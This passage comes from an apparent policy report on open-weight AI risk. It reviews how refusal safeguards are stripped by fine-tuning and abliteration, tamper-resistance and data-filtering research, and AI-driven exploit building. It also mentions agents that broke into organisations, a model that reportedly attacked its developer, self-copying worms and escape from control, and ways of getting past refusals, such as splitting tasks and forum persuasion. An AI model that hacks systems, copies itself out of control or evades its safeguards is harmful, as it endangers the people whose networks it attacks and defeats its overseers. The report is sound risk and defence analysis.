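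Attackers can also use closed models without obtaining the weights. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, used Claude for a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

These cases do not show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI test the most capable models and keep detailed records, and they chose to publish what they found. Someone who runs an open model at home may do none of this. If MiniMax publishes M4 and the reduction in its abilities doesn't last, other people will be able to run a model that reportedly attacked its own developer's systems.

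None of the summer's agents became uncontrolled in the strict sense. In October 2026, Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical, and AISI had seen no clear sign, outside testing, of behaviour like that of its agents. But a successful uncontrolled agent would be hard to confirm. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. To confirm one, investigators would have to find a running copy, then show that no person was directing it and that switching off its machine didn't end the activity elsewhere.

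## Can safeguards survive release?

Some safeguards on closed models, such as classifiers and account bans, depend on the provider's computers, so people who download an open model's weights don't get them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published filters for their open models, which honest businesses may want to use. But users choose what software runs on their own machines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. Rules about who may use a model fail for the same reason, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025).

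Other safeguards are trained into the weights. Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests and refusals until it turns down similar requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden abilities back. Someone who has the weights can change them in this way, whereas a user of a closed model can usually only try to get past its refusals with prompts.

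### How cheap and common removal is

Researchers measure a model's resistance to fine-tuning by how many training steps it can withstand. In each step, the training program processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model could withstand thousands of steps, an attack of that length might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

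Most people don't even need to do this, because they can download models that others have already altered. In 2026 CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a common label for models with their refusals removed, and found more than 8,000 models. Many are probably versions of the same originals. The Centre for Future Generations reported hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss alone within months of its release.

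Tampering that stops a model from refusing harmful requests may also make it less capable, so *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters. They excluded attempts that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full, specific and convincing answer).

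Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, and the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 and one with eight billion scored 0.83, so size gave no protection. These scores don't show that the answers would help anyone carry out an attack, because a convincing answer can be wrong.

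Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless further training made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this change. A company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions could therefore make it less cautious without knowing.

Few developers report testing for any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families released in 2025. Six described some effort to keep harmful material out of the training data. Only OpenAI reported the results of fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, as an attacker would. None of the ten reports mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though developers may have done work they didn't describe.

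### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt at such training came in 2024, when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. It rehearses the attack during training. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, lets a simulated attacker fine-tune a copy to remove it, and measures how far the attacker got. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process many times. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise:

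a·R(attack(θ)) + b·K(θ)

R is the average success of the simulated attacks, K measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and a and b set the balance between them. K is necessary because without it a developer could get perfect resistance by filling the model's weights with random numbers.

One version of TAR measured resistance by the attacker's error and tried to maximize that error. The model learned to make the error very large for the attacker's first few steps, but the error was low in later steps, so the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues then chose a measure that rewarded keeping the attacked model uncertain, and eventually the model stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

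"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against as many as 26 attacks and reported that it could resist hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But the paper assumed an attacker who could run only a limited number of steps, such as 500, and a real attacker can easily run more.

Later tests found much less resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods "in their current state". O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR as a comparison, citing two studies in which it held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

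Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama model that TAR's developers had protected and published. After tampering, its worst harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. But even before tampering, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary version scored about 45%. Some of the drop came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

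Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some worked against a much weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used data with only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made little difference under a full-strength attack. Defences like this might prevent some accidental damage, but they wouldn't stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

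Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers usually break even the best defences within several hundred steps. Developers can test only the attacks they think of, so they can miss others that an attacker might try.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch. If a model has never learned something, an attacker can't recover it with a little fine-tuning and has to teach it to the model.

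The filter first checked each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". Most documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter removed all the others, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those that seemed to be ordinary biology, which lowered the share removed in that phase to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

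O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing biology back to the models. They tested the models with questions about related but harmless knowledge, such as which viruses transfer genes efficiently. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either.

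The filtered models lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, or high-school and college biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of this check because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they had filtered out. A vaccine researcher would probably find the filtered models less useful. The models were also weak for their size and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the study can't show how much filtering would reduce a leading model's performance on difficult work.

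The defence failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. An agent with a search engine could often find that abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search, so the model might add little. But a person with no training may not know what to look for. A model without the background knowledge might also search badly, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

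O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing of a dangerous subject becomes scrambled. It has nearly the opposite strengths to filtering:

| Defence | After further training on the subject | With the answer in the prompt | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails much sooner | Resists | Fails |
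| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists about as well as filtering alone, or slightly better | Resists | Fails |

Even the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost 136 dollars at four dollars an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble obtaining suitable text. The collection they used came from a project that spent more than 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But a single group that managed it could post the restored model for everyone else, so the defence has to hold against even the best-funded attacker.

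*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering may work better on larger models. Its method removes individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered one in the unwanted subject, and the effect grew with scale. The method was also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading technique for removing knowledge from a trained model. But the largest open models are more than a thousand times bigger than a 1.8-billion-parameter model, so the trend may not continue that far.

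Other results are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for niche topics. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of safety, because people who run a model themselves can instead manipulate its prompts or internal signals at much lower cost.

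Filtering training data also seems to keep harmful knowledge out of a model, but not harmful inclinations. Models trained without toxic text haven't become durably resistant to producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

### Could filtering prevent self-copying?

A model's willingness to copy itself is an inclination, so filtering probably wouldn't remove it permanently. Someone who wanted a worm could train the model to comply. To prevent self-copying, a developer would have to remove the model's ability to do it, which looks much harder than removing knowledge of dangerous biology.

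An agent that copies itself has to transfer large files, install software and fix whatever fails to start. The gains in Palisade's tests came almost entirely from improvement at these tasks, which programmers do every day and want help with. Removing everything about servers and software installation from the training data would leave the model of little use to programmers, while removing only discussions of AI systems copying themselves would leave nearly all the necessary skill in place.

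Retraining would also be easier than in biology because manuals for servers and programming tools are free and abundant, so attackers would not need expensive specialist material. An agent could look up any information it lacked. The Toronto worm used published information to exploit flaws newer than its model.

No direct experiment supports any of this. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only biology data, and Hossain and colleagues tested only refusals. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability closely tied to a useful one, and give offensive and defensive hacking as an example.

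On the other hand, self-copying is a sequence of steps, so a developer may be able to prevent it by making just one of them very unlikely. Casper and colleagues think that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard. A developer might therefore remove all text about exploiting security flaws from the training data and keep the rest of programming. If this reduced an agent's chance of breaking into a machine from 90% to 9% and left the other steps unaffected, its chance of completing the whole sequence would also fall by a factor of ten.

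Such a filter would make the model worse at finding flaws for people to fix, which is one of the main uses that supporters of open models cite. It also wouldn't stop an agent that rented a machine, found a password or came across a device without one. Models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training text, so a filtered model might still work out some attacks from what it knew about ordinary programming.

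A developer could go further and release a model for a narrow purpose, such as translation, with almost no programming in its training data. That model would probably be very bad at copying itself, and teaching it to program well would take far more than a few thousand training steps. This may be the most convincing way to use data filtering against self-copying, but it would not suit developers who want their open models to write software and carry out long tasks.

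Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which the developer publishes most of a model but keeps some of its layers on a private server. If the model copied itself, every copy would still need the server, and the developer could refuse to answer it. But users would have to contact the server for every token, which would slow the model down. In research on small models, attackers have easily reconstructed small missing portions, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with a large one. A split model also isn't fully open, since users can't run it independently. Casper and colleagues treat split deployment as a possible stage before full release, when the developer can still watch for unexpected uses.

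### A long test by outsiders

A developer could test whether a safeguard lasts by releasing a model that people want to use and paying outsiders to attack it. Each team might have six months and a million dollars, the minimum computing budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker in its gpt-oss test. The teams could collect new training data, use other models, give the released model a search engine and combine these methods. The developer would keep an unfiltered version private for comparison.

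An attack would succeed if the altered model performed nearly as well as the unfiltered version on practical tasks in the protected subject and lost no more than a tenth of its ordinary ability. The organisers would publish the cost of the cheapest successful attack but not the method. The first trial should use a specialised but harmless subject, so that a successful team wouldn't create a dangerous model.

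In a second trial, the developer could try to remove the model's ability to copy itself while keeping it good at programming. The teams would then try to restore that ability, with all copying confined to an isolated network. If well-funded teams failed for six months, that would seriously weaken the argument that this skill can't be filtered out without much loss of programming ability. Filtering would be hard to defend as a protection against uncontrolled agents if one of the teams restored the skill in a weekend using free manuals.

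Six months without a successful attack would be much better evidence than any defence has now. It wouldn't prove the safeguard was permanent, because a different attack might do better, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. Attackers can keep improving their methods after the trial ends, but the developer can't update the copies people already have. The organisers should therefore keep a prize open for as long as people use the model.

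## Does wide access help defenders or attackers more?

No known safeguard reliably survives release, so a capable open model gives attackers and defenders the same abilities. The companies behind the July 2026 letter think defenders need such models. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Both sides accept that some attackers will use AI whatever happens. They disagree about how much risk a release adds and how much it helps defenders who could already use a closed model. A release makes people safer only if it helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause.

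The balance depends heavily on how quickly each side can adapt. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls that overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes him as replying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

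### Finding a flaw and getting rid of it

To protect people from a software flaw, somebody has to find it, then write, test and publish a fix. The owner of every affected machine then has to install the fix. An attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it) and reach some machines that still lack the fix.

AI has greatly sped up the search for security flaws. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser after scanning the code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a later release fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the more capable Mythos Preview had found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

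These results came from closed models, which Mozilla used with Anthropic's help. Open models can do similar work. Z.ai says its systems found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. When the company announced this in August, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436, about 2%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects. These are the company's own figures, but they show how quickly a list of flaws can outgrow people's capacity to deal with them. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, that many organisations were finding flaws faster than they could fix them even before AI sped up the search.

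Publishing a repair also helps attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Mozilla therefore usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can read the repair itself.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, tested how well an open model could use public security repairs to attack software. Its researchers told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the public code changes made since that version came out. The model had to pick out the security repairs, work out which flaws they fixed and combine several of those flaws into one attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The attacks would have exposed every file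 on the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

Six versions in about 40 days is roughly one a week, so an attacker could have kept a working exploit for the current version nearly all the time, for about $55,000 a year. But the attack also depended on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to build a similar exploit for Chrome and failed. A well-built product can evidently still resist attacks by a model of this kind, although a better model might succeed.

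Closed models can also turn security patches into exploits. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches, without access to the source code.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that machines install a repair at a steady rate, so that the average wait is τ days, and that attackers need x days after publication to build an exploit. The average machine is then exposed to a working exploit for:

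τ·e^(−x/τ) days

If machines wait an average of 30 days for a repair and attackers also need 30 days to build an exploit, a machine is exposed for 11 days on average. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in one day, exposure rises to 29 days. To get back to 11, defenders would have to cut the average wait to 12 days. A model can write the repair faster, but somebody still has to check that the repair doesn't break anything and restart the machines. Defenders who only get better at finding flaws may therefore fall behind, even if they have the same model as the attackers.

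Software that updates itself is much safer than equipment that nobody maintains. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures connected devices, told Sivesind that cheap offensive AI will do the most damage to devices such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems, because their owners often don't know what they have and rarely update them.

### Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2

Supporters of open models most often cite the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading closed models. To do this, the team had to submit real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but CBS News says they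 included Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The model helped reconstruct the order of events, identify stolen login details and separate real damage from decoys. Running it privately also kept the attacker's data, and the login details in it, inside the company. The use of a Chinese model got more attention than the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

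This case is good evidence that a closed model can fail a defender at a critical moment, but weaker evidence that defenders need a model as capable as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was considerably less capable at hacking than the leading closed models, but it was good enough to analyze the log. An older open model would also have been enough if it could do the analysis and wouldn't refuse.

Providers could also solve much of the problem without releasing any weights, by switching off some safeguards for defenders they have checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for such defenders after the break-in. This works for organisations approved before an attack begins, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be among them. The Indian Express reports that security researchers had previously complained about over-strict safeguards. Hugging Face advised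 defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Private help for criminals

GLM-5.2 offers criminals the same privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points out that criminals who used a closed model had to hide from its provider. Even if they got past the model's refusals, the provider kept a record that could later reveal their methods and targets. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on eight data-centre chips in a warehouse leaves no such record. Saxe expects a black market in access to altered open models, like those in malware and stolen passwords.

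Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes posts on Russian-language forums about how easily the model could be persuaded to help. Some users got it to explain how to bypass its restrictions. Others told it they wanted to protect their company. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said that criminals who used to buy special malicious models from one another could now build their own and use them for phishing emails and fraud.

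However, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had described the forum posts, told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use "just aren't that good right now", and that few criminals had the skill to use AI to attack on a much larger scale. He spoke about a week after GLM-5.2 came out, so he was mostly describing work done with earlier models. GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits, followed in August.

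Public evidence about misuse also covers closed models better than open ones. Anthropic could monitor how people used Claude, so it discovered that people had used it in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Misuse of an open model may go unrecorded, and victims often can't tell what attacked them. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell at first. A lack of reported attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

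Saxe thinks it is too late for governments to try to suppress open models, and that security teams should get the best models quickly, even if some attackers get them too. He notes that defenders have so far used leading models to fix flaws far faster than attackers have exploited new ones.

### How capable GLM-5.2 is

Some early reports said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos. They relied largely on the security company Semgrep's test for one kind of flaw in web applications, where changing a number in a request can reveal somebody else's data. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 32% to 37%.

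The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models, ran a broader set of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It was well behind the best closed models:

| Model | ExploitBench | Hard capture-the-flag challenges |
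|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and the fix for each. The model builds the most powerful exploit it can and earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run any code. A score of 21.4% means the model earned about a fifth of the available points, not that it completed an attack on a fifth of the flaws.

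CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, for these tests, so the table shows what each model can do rather than what a criminal could get from it. An ordinary customer of Opus 4.8 would run into those safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks, although it refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. For an attacker without special access, Opus 4.8's advantage over GLM-5.2 is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and GLM-5.2 may even be more useful.

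Later open models have done better. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported ExploitBench scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best closed models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack.

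GLM-5.3 then made up much of the difference on at least one measure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result agrees reasonably well with Epoch's Firefox test.

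### The lag as time to prepare

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The estimates for 2026 are fairly close to one another:

| What the researchers measured | Open models | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
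| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the time to prepare seems to have shrunk. It considers the network result less certain because it has fewer tests of that kind. It warns against using the results to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances in April 2026. Open models also cost less to use. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

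Defenders have used the time to find flaws. By late May, about 200 organisations that Anthropic had approved to use Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Sivesind. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. The blogger jyn thinks both programmes have done a lot of good, but that with GLM-5.3-Flash, cyberattacks can now "be run in a for loop", meaning over and over with almost no human effort.

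The delay doesn't help organisations that have no access to the closed model. In June, the US government's order cut off everyone's access to Mythos for two weeks, an eighth of a four-month delay, and only about 100 American organisations regained access at first. Estimates of the delay can also be too long. In May, Amodei reportedly estimated that defenders had six to twelve months before comparable abilities became widely available, but GLM-5.3's weights came out about four months later.

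Repairs often take longer than this to reach most machines. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on their systems once a repair was available, and about 8% were still unrepaired after a year. Suppose it takes two months to find a flaw with a closed model and write the repair, and the unrepaired share then halves every 55 days. If an equally capable open model appeared four months after the closed one, 46% of the affected systems would still be unrepaired, compared with 15% if it appeared after seven months.

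Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it and approved security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the same pace of repair, two weeks would be enough to fix about 16% of affected systems, even if every repair were ready on the first day. The pause could give the partners time to repair their own software, but it could do little for everyone else.

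The delay also helps more with old flaws than with new ones. Defenders can use a closed model to find and fix the flaws that have built up in a program over 20 years, and most of the benefit lasts. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and every repair they publish points attackers with an open model to a flaw they can exploit on systems that haven't installed it. Against these attacks, a few months' head start helps less than installing repairs faster.

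Better records could show which side is gaining. For each serious flaw, researchers would need the dates of the repair and the first known attack, and the share of machines repaired each week. Makers of self-updating software already know that share. Researchers could then test whether GLM-5.3 can build an exploit for each flaw. If attacks after August 2026 came sooner than before on the flaws it can exploit, but not on the others, the model's release would probably be responsible. The benefit to defenders is harder to measure. Investigators could record in incident reports which model they used, whether a closed model had refused to help and how long approved access would have taken.

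### Biology

Amodei's main example of an imbalance is biological. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could start a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defence would then be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", as it was with Covid-19 despite the American government's crash programme to develop vaccines.

A delay also does more harm in a pandemic. A computer without the latest update mainly puts its owner and a few others at risk, whereas infections multiply. If cases doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a million in 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, has set 100 days as its target for producing a vaccine against a new disease.

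AI could also speed up vaccine development, but an open model can't do much to shorten trials and manufacturing, which took most of the time for Moderna's Covid vaccine. Moderna designed the vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. The companies and laboratories that do this work are also few and easy to identify, so AI developers could give them a closed model with fewer restrictions. Wide access therefore seems to add less to defence in biology than in software, where almost every organisation has machines to protect. It still has some value for researchers who can't get an American company's approval or can't afford its prices.

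Another reply is that defence can begin before there is a vaccine. Good masks, filtered air and early detection work against many diseases, including new ones. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make dangerous sequences, which would make Amodei's "widely available materials" harder to obtain. These measures could help defenders a great deal, but only if governments and companies pay for them before an attack.

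The best reply is that attackers must do physical work too. Growing cells and viruses takes practice, so a written answer may not be enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the only randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this work in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models of the time. The participants attempted a series of harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

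Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, but even that difference could be chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from modestly less likely to more than twice as likely.

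The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 360 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who are probably the more dangerous users, or about the models of late 2026.

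Results from written tests are more worrying. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. The trial suggests that a model can do very well on written tests without making a beginner much more successful in the laboratory.

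Biological attacks, unlike cyberattacks, are too rare to provide the data. Researchers would have to repeat the trial every year with a larger group, using the best open model with its refusals removed and including some people with a year or two of laboratory experience. If participants succeeded about as often as people with only the internet, the case for withholding models on biological grounds would be much weaker. If they clearly succeeded more often, how much that mattered would depend on how fast defenders could respond. Governments could measure that speed in exercises with a harmless virus, timing every stage from the first sample to the delivery of masks, tests and vaccines.

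## Can release be restricted, and can networks be defended?

To stop a dangerous model from spreading, a government must restrict the developer, the site that hosts the file, the people who run the model, or the sellers and owners of the machines it runs on. Any such measure applies to only some of them, and most don't affect copies that people already have. In June 2026, one company withdrew its best models to comply with a government order. Within about a day of that, another company published a model that no government could withdraw.

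### Fable, Mythos and GLM-5.2

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had launched both models days before. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

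A second letter on 26 June let some approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had eased officials' concerns about people bypassing the safeguards, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable returned the next day. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

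Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the first letter and advertised that any business could download and run it regardless of borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to American policy. The order may have affected the timing and the advertising, but Z.ai can't have trained a model of that size in a day.

For people who want to keep the most capable models closed, the episode shows that a government can stop a closed model almost at once, which nobody could have done to GLM-5.2 after its release. For supporters of open models, it shows the danger of depending on a closed one. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Both lessons follow from Anthropic's control of every authorised copy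 of its models.

The episode is much weaker evidence of whether the order made anyone safer. GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos-class models at hacking, so its release didn't replace what the order had taken away. It's also unclear whether any attacker had been using the flaw in Fable's safeguards.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on export control law, which covers goods and technology that leave the country and some technology that foreigners receive inside it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating access to a model as an export is novel.

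Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why export rules may not cover access to Fable. Customers receive the model's answers, but never its weights or source code. The department had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to a technology didn't amount to releasing it. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States leave out compiled programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) found the department's legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

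Export law fits weights better, since anyone who downloads them does receive the technology. However, the export rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. A company that had already published a model's weights might therefore not need a licence to let a Canadian download them, even though Anthropic needed one to let the same Canadian ask Fable a question. The department could still try to stop an American developer by sending a similar letter before publication, but there would be little left to control afterwards.

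### Bans on use

Governments have several ways to restrict open models, but most of them work only before release or only on people who obey the law:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Where officials can enforce it | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Businesses and public bodies in one country | Cloud companies, government suppliers, audits | Some owners stop running them |
| Licence to publish | Developers in one country | The few companies that train leading models | None |
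| Export control on weights | Exporters in one country | The developer, before publication | None |
| Duties on hosting sites | Large public sites | Countries where the sites have staff or money | Harder to find, but private copies remain |
| Limits on chips | Makers and sellers of chips | Factories, shipping and customs | Fewer machines can run the largest models |

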